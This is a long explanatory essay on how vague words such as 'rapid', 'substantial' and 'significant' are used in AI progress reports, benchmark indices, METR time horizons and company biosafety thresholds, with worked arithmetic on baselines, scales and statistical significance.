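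These figures describe AI in 2025 or earlier, and models have since improved far beyond them. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The table is evidence of how these reports use the words, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### One word for many ratios

Bengio and colleagues use "rapid" or "rapidly" in four of the rows, for ratios from about three to several hundred. The ratios differ partly because the periods differ in length. Two of the four rows describe the same trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year and more than a thousand in six.

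The other two both cover roughly a year, but their ratios differ by a factor of more than three. The ratio exaggerates progress on FrontierMath because the first score was close to zero. From 25%, the score can at most quadruple, to 100%.

"Dramatically" can describe how fast something grows or how much that speed changes. Computing power that grows fivefold every year is growing dramatically, but its growth isn't accelerating. Bengio and colleagues illustrate "dramatically accelerate" with a threefold change in speed, and Anthropic uses a factor of two for much the same idea.

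A single growth rate described as "dramatic" can cover very different amounts of progress. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of training methods grows 3x a year, though the true rate could be anywhere from 2x to 6x. Over four years, 2x compounds to a 16-fold gain, 3x to 81-fold and 6x to about 1,300-fold. They add that progress at the upper end would let developers match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. That looks like a mistake, because a 10- to 100-fold gain in four years needs only about 1.8x to 3.2x a year.

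Bengio and colleagues also use different words for similar ratios. They call the effect of warning labels "modest", though the labels doubled people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos. They call it a "sharp" drop when AI success rates fall by half or slightly more on longer tasks. The difference makes more sense in percentage points, since accuracy rose by 11 points and success rates fell by at least 25. They also seem to have judged the labels by how well people could spot the fakes, because they point out that most people still failed.

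These words don't have fixed sizes. "Modest" comes after "substantially" in this list, which runs from small to large, because the two words come from different authors. Greenblatt's post uses "somewhat" for smaller changes than "substantially", for both speeds and probabilities. This fits the survey evidence that people agree much more on the order of such words than on their sizes, although four examples from one author are weak support.

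### Greenblatt's "somewhat faster"

Greenblatt wrote that AI progress in 2025 was probably "somewhat faster than the historical rate", at least on software engineering tasks, "but not much faster". He then put the difference at "around 50%". By his figures, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so:

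speed-up = old doubling time / new doubling time

This gives 210/135 = 1.56 against the historical pace and 185/135 = 1.37 against 2024. His "around 50%" is therefore a fair rounding of the increase over the historical pace, but the increase over 2024 is nearly 40%.

Many people would call a 50% speed-up large, and its effects would be large if it lasted. Over four years, time horizons would become about 120 times longer with a doubling time of 210 days, and about 1,800 times longer with a doubling time of 135 days.

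Greenblatt chose the weaker word for two reasons. First, progress was slower than he had thought possible. Before 2025 he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours (at 50% success) by August. Bengio and colleagues put the best systems of 2025 at only about two to two and a half hours. Second, the speed-up might not last. He thought the data were consistent with a one-time gain when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by growth closer to the old rate. For the next two years he expected a doubling time of about 170 days, only 1.24 times the historical speed.

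Elsewhere in the post, Greenblatt calls a hypothetical doubling time of 96 days "substantially faster" than he expects. That would be 1.8 times his expected pace and 2.2 times the historical one. Relative to the historical pace, then, 1.56x was "not much faster" and 2.2x would have been more than enough for "substantially". He doesn't say where the line falls between them, and he may not have had one in mind.

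He uses "substantially less likely" more loosely, in a subtitle about AGI arriving before 2029. The figures beneath it, a fall from 25% to about 15%, are for a related but different event, AI that can fully automate AI research. The change also looks smaller when stated as the chance that this would *not* happen by the start of 2029, which rose from 75% to about 85%. Few people would call that "substantially more likely".

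He uses the same phrase in a footnote about his disagreement with another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, over whether time horizons will grow much faster than a steady exponential trend before AI can reliably do month-long tasks. Greenblatt gives this a 10% or 15% chance and Kokotajlo about 35%, so "substantially less likely" here means a gap of 20 to 25 percentage points, compared with 10 in the subtitle. In the most precise wording in the post, Greenblatt also defines "much faster" in this footnote as an average pace twice as fast as his 170-day trend, so both men's probabilities refer to the same event.

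### How the baseline changes the word

Greenblatt's historical pace of one doubling every 210 days is the same seven-month doubling that Bengio and colleagues describe as "lengthening rapidly". Bengio and colleagues compare time horizons with their 2019 levels, while Greenblatt compares the rate of growth with its own past. If 2025 had exactly matched the trend, Bengio and colleagues could still have written "rapidly", and Greenblatt would have written "no faster". A reader comparing the two works might wrongly think they disagreed about the pace of AI.

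Whether a report gives a share or a count also affects how large a figure seems. Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. They call this a "non-negligible number" of people, though 0.07% could easily seem negligible as a share.

Some figures in these reports lack the baseline needed to support the wording. One report states that AI adoption has "accelerated" because the share of US workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. This is fast growth, but the passage doesn't give an earlier growth rate to show that adoption sped up.

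They also write that experts forecast "major progress" in problem-solving by 2027–2028. The forecast is a 50% chance that AI will solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. They give current scores only for the full set of problems, which includes much harder ones, so a reader cannot work out how large a rise would count as "major".

Even when a report gives a figure, it may be unclear whether "significantly" means "by a large amount" or refers to statistical significance. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated content can "significantly change people's opinions and behaviour". Two of the studies they cite found shifts of 12 and 13 percentage points. Those shifts may be large enough for the everyday sense of the word, but one of the studies had 76,977 participants, so a shift of a point or two would probably also have been statistically significant.

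### Where the figures drop out

The chapters by Bengio and colleagues contain most of these numbers, but their executive summary leaves out the ones about the growth of capabilities. It says systems are "rapidly becoming more capable" and mentions "particularly large performance gains" on complex reasoning tasks, but doesn't give the FrontierMath scores or the seven-month doubling. It also says progress could "accelerate dramatically", without giving the threefold pace. Lack of space can't fully explain these omissions, because a separate page of key developments fits a comparison into one line, saying that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, "up from under 10 minutes a year ago".

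The word "reliably" in that line is also vague. In the chapters it means a success rate of 80%, which Bengio and colleagues say is probably too low for unsupervised AI work in many professional settings.

A figure's meaning can also change when a summary repeats it. According to the executive summary, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". In the chapter on cyberattacks, the 77% refers to vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in the software. Nobody knows how many others it contained, so a percentage of the total can't be calculated.

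The forecasts for computing power disagree within a single section. In the box at its start, the computing power used to train the largest models grows 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text it grows about 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the gap. They may have counted different numbers of years, since fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. A technical supplement to the section gives a 10,000-fold rise between 2023 and 2030, or about 3.7x a year rather than 5x. All of these figures would fit "grown dramatically", so a reader who saw only those words would not notice the disagreement.

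Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" compared with internet access alone in a study that used harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. They don't say how much better the people with AI did, though they note that earlier studies found small effects or none.

Words for size can also appear when one publisher repeats another's text. The page of key developments says that AI capabilities "have continued to improve", while the press release of 3 February 2026, carried by Vietnam Investment Review (2026), says they "have continued to improve rapidly". A heading in the executive summary also says "rapidly", but the release added the word to a sentence that did not have it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update*, which summarises an interim update to the first edition, lists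 as a key finding that capabilities "have improved significantly" in mathematics, coding and scientific research, with no figure beside it.

### Likelihood words in the same report

Bengio and colleagues define many technical terms, but they don't give a probability for "likely" in their introductory pages or their chapters on capabilities and risks. They use the word in important forecasts, for example that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks".

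Bengio and colleagues come closest to a scale in a table on cyber threats. They rate AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. Both judgments rest on reports that attackers use AI in this way. For phishing and deepfakes, they add that the work is clearly within AI's capabilities. This explains why one judgment is stronger than the other, but not whether "likely" means 60% or 85%. In the row on influence operations, they also quote an outside assessment that these activities will "almost certainly" become more sophisticated. That phrase may follow a different scale from their own "likely".

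The reports take their probabilities for the future of AI, such as the 50% chance for FrontierMath, from surveys of forecasters. They give their own judgments in words, which can hide the kind of disagreement that Sherman Kent found on his own board.

Greenblatt, writing only for himself, described one outcome as "pretty unlikely (25%?)". The question mark suggests that he wasn't very confident in the figure. It was still worth including, because readers in surveys take "unlikely" to mean about 15% on average.

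## Why can one advance look large on one measure and small on another?

Adding a figure to a word such as "substantial" removes much of its vagueness, but one change can have several correct figures. Suppose one AI model's score on a test rises from 50% to 55%, and another's rises from 90% to 95%:

| Measure of the gain | 50% to 55% | 90% to 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 5 | 5 |
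| Relative rise in the score | 10% | 5.6% |
| Relative fall in errors | 10% | 50% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score of s. The two gains are equal in points. The rise from 50% is nearly twice as big as the other relative to the starting score, but a fifth as big measured by the proportional fall in errors.

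Which measure to use depends on what the model is for. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets 90% of steps right will finish about 35% of such tasks, and one that gets 95% right will finish about 60%. A model that improves from 50% to 55% will still fail almost every time. But for someone who checks and corrects every answer by hand, either gain means five fewer corrections per hundred answers.

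### Order, gaps and ratios

Scales differ in which comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up could be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length or time, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

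The claim that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. "Progress has sped up" compares the sizes of two gains, so it requires an interval scale, and "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. A test score is a ratio scale for the number of right answers, since 60 is twice 30, but it may be only an ordinal scale for mathematical ability.

The table below follows an imaginary model through four yearly versions of the same test. Every row comes from the same answers.

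| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% | 25, 15 and 6.4 points | Slowing |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.10 each year | Steady |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 2, 6 and 18 | Accelerating |

The model got better every year in all three rows. Whether its progress slowed down depends on the row, and no further testing of this model on these questions could settle that.

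### Do benchmark scores have units?

Many people plot benchmark scores over time and look for jumps or bends in the curve. In the forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argued that this reveals nothing real unless the scores have natural units, and that most don't. A typical benchmark score is the fraction of a mixed set of tasks completed, so the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

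For example, suppose a model masters one new level of difficulty each year. On a test with 10 easy, 20 medium and 40 hard tasks, it gains 10 tasks, then 20, then 40, which looks like acceleration. If the test had 40 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard tasks, the same progress would look like a slowdown.

Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its original three tiers. A gain of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems. Someone has to look at which problems it solved to find out, because the score would rise by the same amount either way.

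Two measures can even rank the same models differently. If one model solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, while another solves 60% and 5%, it isn't clear which is better at mathematics. Lizka thought that two of Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, roughly fit this pattern in December 2025.

Lizka admits having no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the argument is about what scores mean and doesn't rest on a statistical result. It still leaves plenty of uses for benchmarks, such as recording when a model first passes a milestone or how many months one group of models lags behind another, since months are a natural unit even when the score has none. Lizka is also less concerned about measures that estimate a real-world quantity, such as METR's time horizons.

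### Task length in human time

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), whose title later became *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The extra word is a useful reminder of what the tasks are. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers assemble a set of tasks, 170 in the original paper.
2. People with relevant expertise attempt them, and the researchers record how long the successful ones take.
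3. AI agents (models set up to take actions as well as write text) attempt the same tasks, and the researchers record how often they succeed.
4. For each model, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that links its chance of success to the human time, then find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

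Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on half-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% success is 30 minutes.

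Minutes have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but the model with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has collected data on two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.1 was released in August 2025 with a horizon of 114 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 was released that November with a horizon of 289 minutes. Measured in minutes, that gain exceeds all the progress earlier models had made. The same gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 11 between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.1. The average score on METR's tasks rose by only 8 percentage points, from 67% to 75%.

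The horizons are also uncertain. Epoch AI's data give a range of 109 to 1,225 minutes for Opus 4.5, which overlaps with the range for Opus 4.1. METR (2026) narrowed the range in an update called Time Horizon 1.1, but the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Of the 31 tasks in the update that take a human eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

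Measurement error tends to affect growth rates less than levels. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

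### One index from many benchmarks

Another way to address the y-axis problem is to estimate model capability and benchmark difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed with researchers from Google DeepMind and described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025). A single benchmark is informative only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combined about 40 benchmarks to compare about 200 models, most of which had scores on only some of them.

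They assumed that each model m has one number for its capability, C, and that each benchmark b has one for its difficulty, D, and one for its slope, α. The predicted score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Finally, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale.

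For example, on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, and models at 140, 150 and 160 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. Each step is 10 points of capability, but the gains in score are 38, 38 and 10 points. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120, the step from 140 to 150 would raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and most readers would see no progress.

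The formula also means that capability rises in proportion to the log-odds of the score. On any one benchmark, then, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for 3.7 times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 55%. This follows from the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose, not from a finding about AI. A somewhat different curve might fit the scores about as well and would change the gaps between models, so the ECI is an interval scale only if the assumed curve is right. It is not a ratio scale, because its zero is arbitrary. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130. The unit is arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues put a typical year's improvement at 0.6 units on the paper's scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the same improvement is 13 points on the published index.

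Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks removes their distortions. Benchmark makers face similar pressures, such as the need for tests that distinguish current models, so the distortions may all skew results in the same direction. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth only about three independent pieces of evidence.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the two years to December 2025 as over the two years before, with "a 90% acceleration in April 2024". The analysis covered 149 models released since December 2021. Epoch AI kept only those that set a new record, which left 17 points, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and kept the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that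 date and 15.5 after it:

15.459 / 8.337 = 1.85

This is an 85% acceleration, rounded up to 90% in the headline. The ECI's arbitrary unit and zero cancel out of the ratio, but the ratio still depends on the S-curve, because stretching the top of the scale relative to the bottom would change one slope more than the other.

The analysis has only 17 data points. When Epoch AI repeated it on random resamples of these points, the middle 90% of the ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the breakpoint fell anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines still scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that bends upwards, so the evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for a sudden break.

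Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI calls the two results consistent and doesn't explain why one is more than twice the other, but there are several likely reasons.

They may not really differ. A 40% acceleration is a ratio of 1.4, which lies inside the ECI's range of 1.3 to 3.1.

An acceleration in time horizon normally means that doublings come more often, whereas the ECI figure compares points per year. The two ratios would have to match only if every doubling of the horizon corresponded to the same number of ECI points. The ECI also covers a wider range of subjects than METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

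The size of the acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the break. If the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, someone who put the break in October would include six months of fast growth in the baseline. Over the two years before October, the baseline would average 10.1 points a year, and the acceleration would be only 53%. Greenblatt's figure of "around 50%" for Redwood Research used another baseline, the whole historical trend.

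Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) returned to the question in April, fitting eight possible curves to early data from four measures and checking how well each curve predicted the following six months. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these three, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This is a third estimate of the size of what may be a single acceleration, and it is larger partly because it compares two kinds of model rather than two periods.

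The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions AI companies have not been training their models for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. They are therefore weak evidence that AI progress sped up in other kinds of work.

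Even within the ECI, the timing of a speed-up depends on which companies' models are included. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change that year, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The speed-up therefore appears in 2024 on a chart of the best model from any company, but more than a year later on a chart of Anthropic's models alone. Anthropic now tracks its own pace with the slope of a similar index.

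### From benchmarks to real work

A model can also gain much more on benchmarks than in practical use. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real issues from software projects. It passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam made a broader comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. When he matched them by model, the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours,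 or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concluded that AI in the real world is "dramatically inferior" to what the extrapolated charts suggest.

OpenAI's internal results do look modest beside 26.7 hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that Naam used. Between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, at 23 and 22, but the first rate doubled while the second rose to 2.7 times its starting level.

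A rough calculation shows how much Naam's ratios depend on the 80% cut-off. A curve like METR's, drawn through October's success rates of 46% and 35%, each placed at the middle of its range of task lengths, crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The internal 50% horizon is therefore about eight times as long as the 80% horizon. On METR's benchmark in 2025, the 50% horizon was about four or five times as long as the 80% one. If the benchmark ratio still holds, the gap between benchmark and workplace is a little over half as large at 50% success as at 80%, though still very large.

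Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum: the ECI may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he used, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at a high cut-off. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a quarter were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. The conversion is also a weak point because it extends a relationship between ECI scores and horizons beyond the range where METR has good measurements. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Naam's figures are good evidence against reading an extrapolated horizon as the length of job an AI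 can take over, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving.

OpenAI's own trend has a similar problem, because the mix of tasks changed during the year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If a workload contained only these two kinds of task and the share of checks grew from 30% to 60%, overall success would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

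In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and gives no success rate, whereas Naam's comparison requires 80%.

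Measures of activity can grow faster still. The Rundown AI reports that agents' running time at OpenAI rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Fortune (2026) had written in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day its researchers worked. If that figure also measured running time, "output" was the wrong word, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

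Counts of activity can mislead at any firm that writes software. Developers told to double their output can split their work into smaller code changes, so a doubled count doesn't show that the firm got twice as much useful software. Faster coding also speeds up only part of a software release. Suppose writing code takes half the time, and AI makes it three times as fast. If design, review and testing take as long as before, the whole release becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

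## What counts as "significant" help in company safety thresholds?

Words like "substantial" and "significant" have more direct consequences in a company's safety rules than in a report or forecast, because they can determine how tightly the company guards a model. The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they plan to do when a model has them. Under a typical rule, once a model gives people significant help towards building a biological weapon, the company will apply stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

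The table compares these rules at six companies. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in December 2026. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company is rewriting, as Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The wording for the other four comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published in May 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong. Those four may have changed their rules since.

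| Company | Words for the help | Who receives it | Compared with | Wording from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | People with few resources | Not stated | May 2025 |
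| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift" (High level), "significantly lowers the barriers" (Critical level) | Medium-skilled people (High), low-skilled people (Critical) | Not stated | May 2025 |
| Amazon | "material uplift" | Non-experts | Other publicly available research or tools | May 2025 |
| Meta | "sufficient" capabilities to succeed | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Resources available today | May 2025 |

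None of the six thresholds gives a number. Google DeepMind's uses two vague words, one for the help and one for its effect. Meta's describes what the group ends up able to do, so it doesn't quite fit the Forum's statement that all the thresholds describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

The Forum acknowledged that because "significant" is ambiguous, developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable, which makes it hard to compare companies' standards. It suggested that the industry might agree on a meaning, but its own explanations use similarly ambiguous words. A model crosses the threshold when it "meaningfully reduces" the expertise, resources or time that an attacker needs, and one sign of this is that it does certain tasks "significantly better" than other resources. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for the same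 model and make opposite decisions, even though each followed its own rules.

Vague thresholds are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

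Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they accept that the scoring involved judgment. They also compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't entirely due to limits on what anyone knows how to write. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

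### Help compared with what?

The baseline can change the answer more than the adjective does. Suppose that an untrained group's chance of producing a weapon is 2% with the tools of 2021, 4% with the resources of 2023, 8% with everything available today except a new model, and 10% with the new model. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such case:

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Uplift |
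| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10% | 5x, or 8 points |
| Resources of 2023 | 4% | 10% | 2.5x, or 6 points |
| Everything available today | 8% | 10% | 1.25x, or 2 points |

A company with OpenAI's baseline would probably call this help meaningful. A company with Amazon's might not.

The Frontier Model Forum gives an argument for each baseline. If the baseline moves, each new model is compared with tools that already include its predecessors. Five releases in a row could each multiply a group's chance of success by 1.25, tripling it from 8% to about 24%, without any single release looking important. A fixed baseline year prevents this but may be too rigid to last. Eventually even an old model that anyone can download will look far better than the tools of 2021, and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The Forum left the choice of baseline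 open.

A fixed baseline is also hard to test against. Researchers measuring uplift relative to 2021 can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, because today's search engines return answers written by AI.

A government that wants to know how dangerous the world has become needs the fixed-year baseline. A company deciding whether to release a model has some reason to ask what that model adds to what is already available. A company can report both, and Anthropic's August 2026 report does so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

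Anthropic's threshold used to be more specific about this. In the version the Forum listed in May 2025, Anthropic compared full access to the model with "2023-level online resources" and assumed that the attackers had funding, up to a year and no initial expertise. By April 2026, the corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept "significantly" but no longer included the baseline or the time limit.

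### A significant result can be a small one

Companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold partly from test results. In test results, "significant" usually means statistically significant, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

Suppose one model answers 73% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 70% of a similar set of 500. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the gap:

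SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With scores of 0.73 and 0.70 and n = 500, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1971/500 + 0.21/500) = 0.0285, or about 2.9 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is about one standard error. Researchers usually call a gap significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so this gap is not significant.

On 50,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.29 points, so the same 3-point gap is more than ten standard errors and highly statistically significant. The extra questions show that the gap is real and narrow the range of plausible sizes, but neither test shows whether 3 points matters. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to +8.6 points on 500 questions and from 2.4 to 3.6 on 50,000.

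The design of the test can also change whether a result is significant. If both models answer the same 500 questions, a researcher can ignore the questions on which they agree. Suppose the better model correctly answers 33 questions that the weaker one misses, and misses 18 that the weaker one gets right. The gap is again 15 questions, or 3 points, but the standard error is now only 1.4 points, so the result is significant.

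Benchmarks can have thousands of questions, so even small gains are often statistically significant. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so they are small, and even a large effect may not be statistically significant. Missing a large effect is the more worrying problem for safety thresholds, because they concern what people can do with a model's help.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, is a good example because it measured uplift directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators were blinded to the groups.

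The main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the models of 2025 were below the companies' thresholds, because "significant" help in those thresholds doesn't mean a statistically significant difference.

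The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. In relative terms, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if AI raised the rate from 6.6% to more than 20%. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

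The other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, with the biggest gap being 68.8% against 55.3%. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

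In the trial, AI models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work, since the interval for the AI group's completion rate stops at about 13%. So the models didn't provide "significant help" if that means turning an ordinary beginner into a competent practitioner within a few weeks. It's unclear from the trial whether they provided it in the weaker sense of doubling a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not "substantially" increase completion but brought a "modest" benefit. The modest benefit seems fair as a best guess, but the data rule out a substantial increase only if "substantial" means a rise of nearly threefold or more.

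The smallest effect that should count also depends on the harm. A 1.4-fold rise in the chance of passing an exam is welcome, but the same rise in the chance that somebody starts a pandemic could be intolerable, even though it is too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. A company that waits for a statistically significant result before it acts is implicitly choosing a cut-off that depends on how many volunteers the researchers could recruit.

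The trial doesn't match the written thresholds very closely either. Its baseline was the internet of 2025, not the 2021 tools in OpenAI's threshold, and its few weeks were much less than the year that Anthropic used to assume. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

### Describing a case

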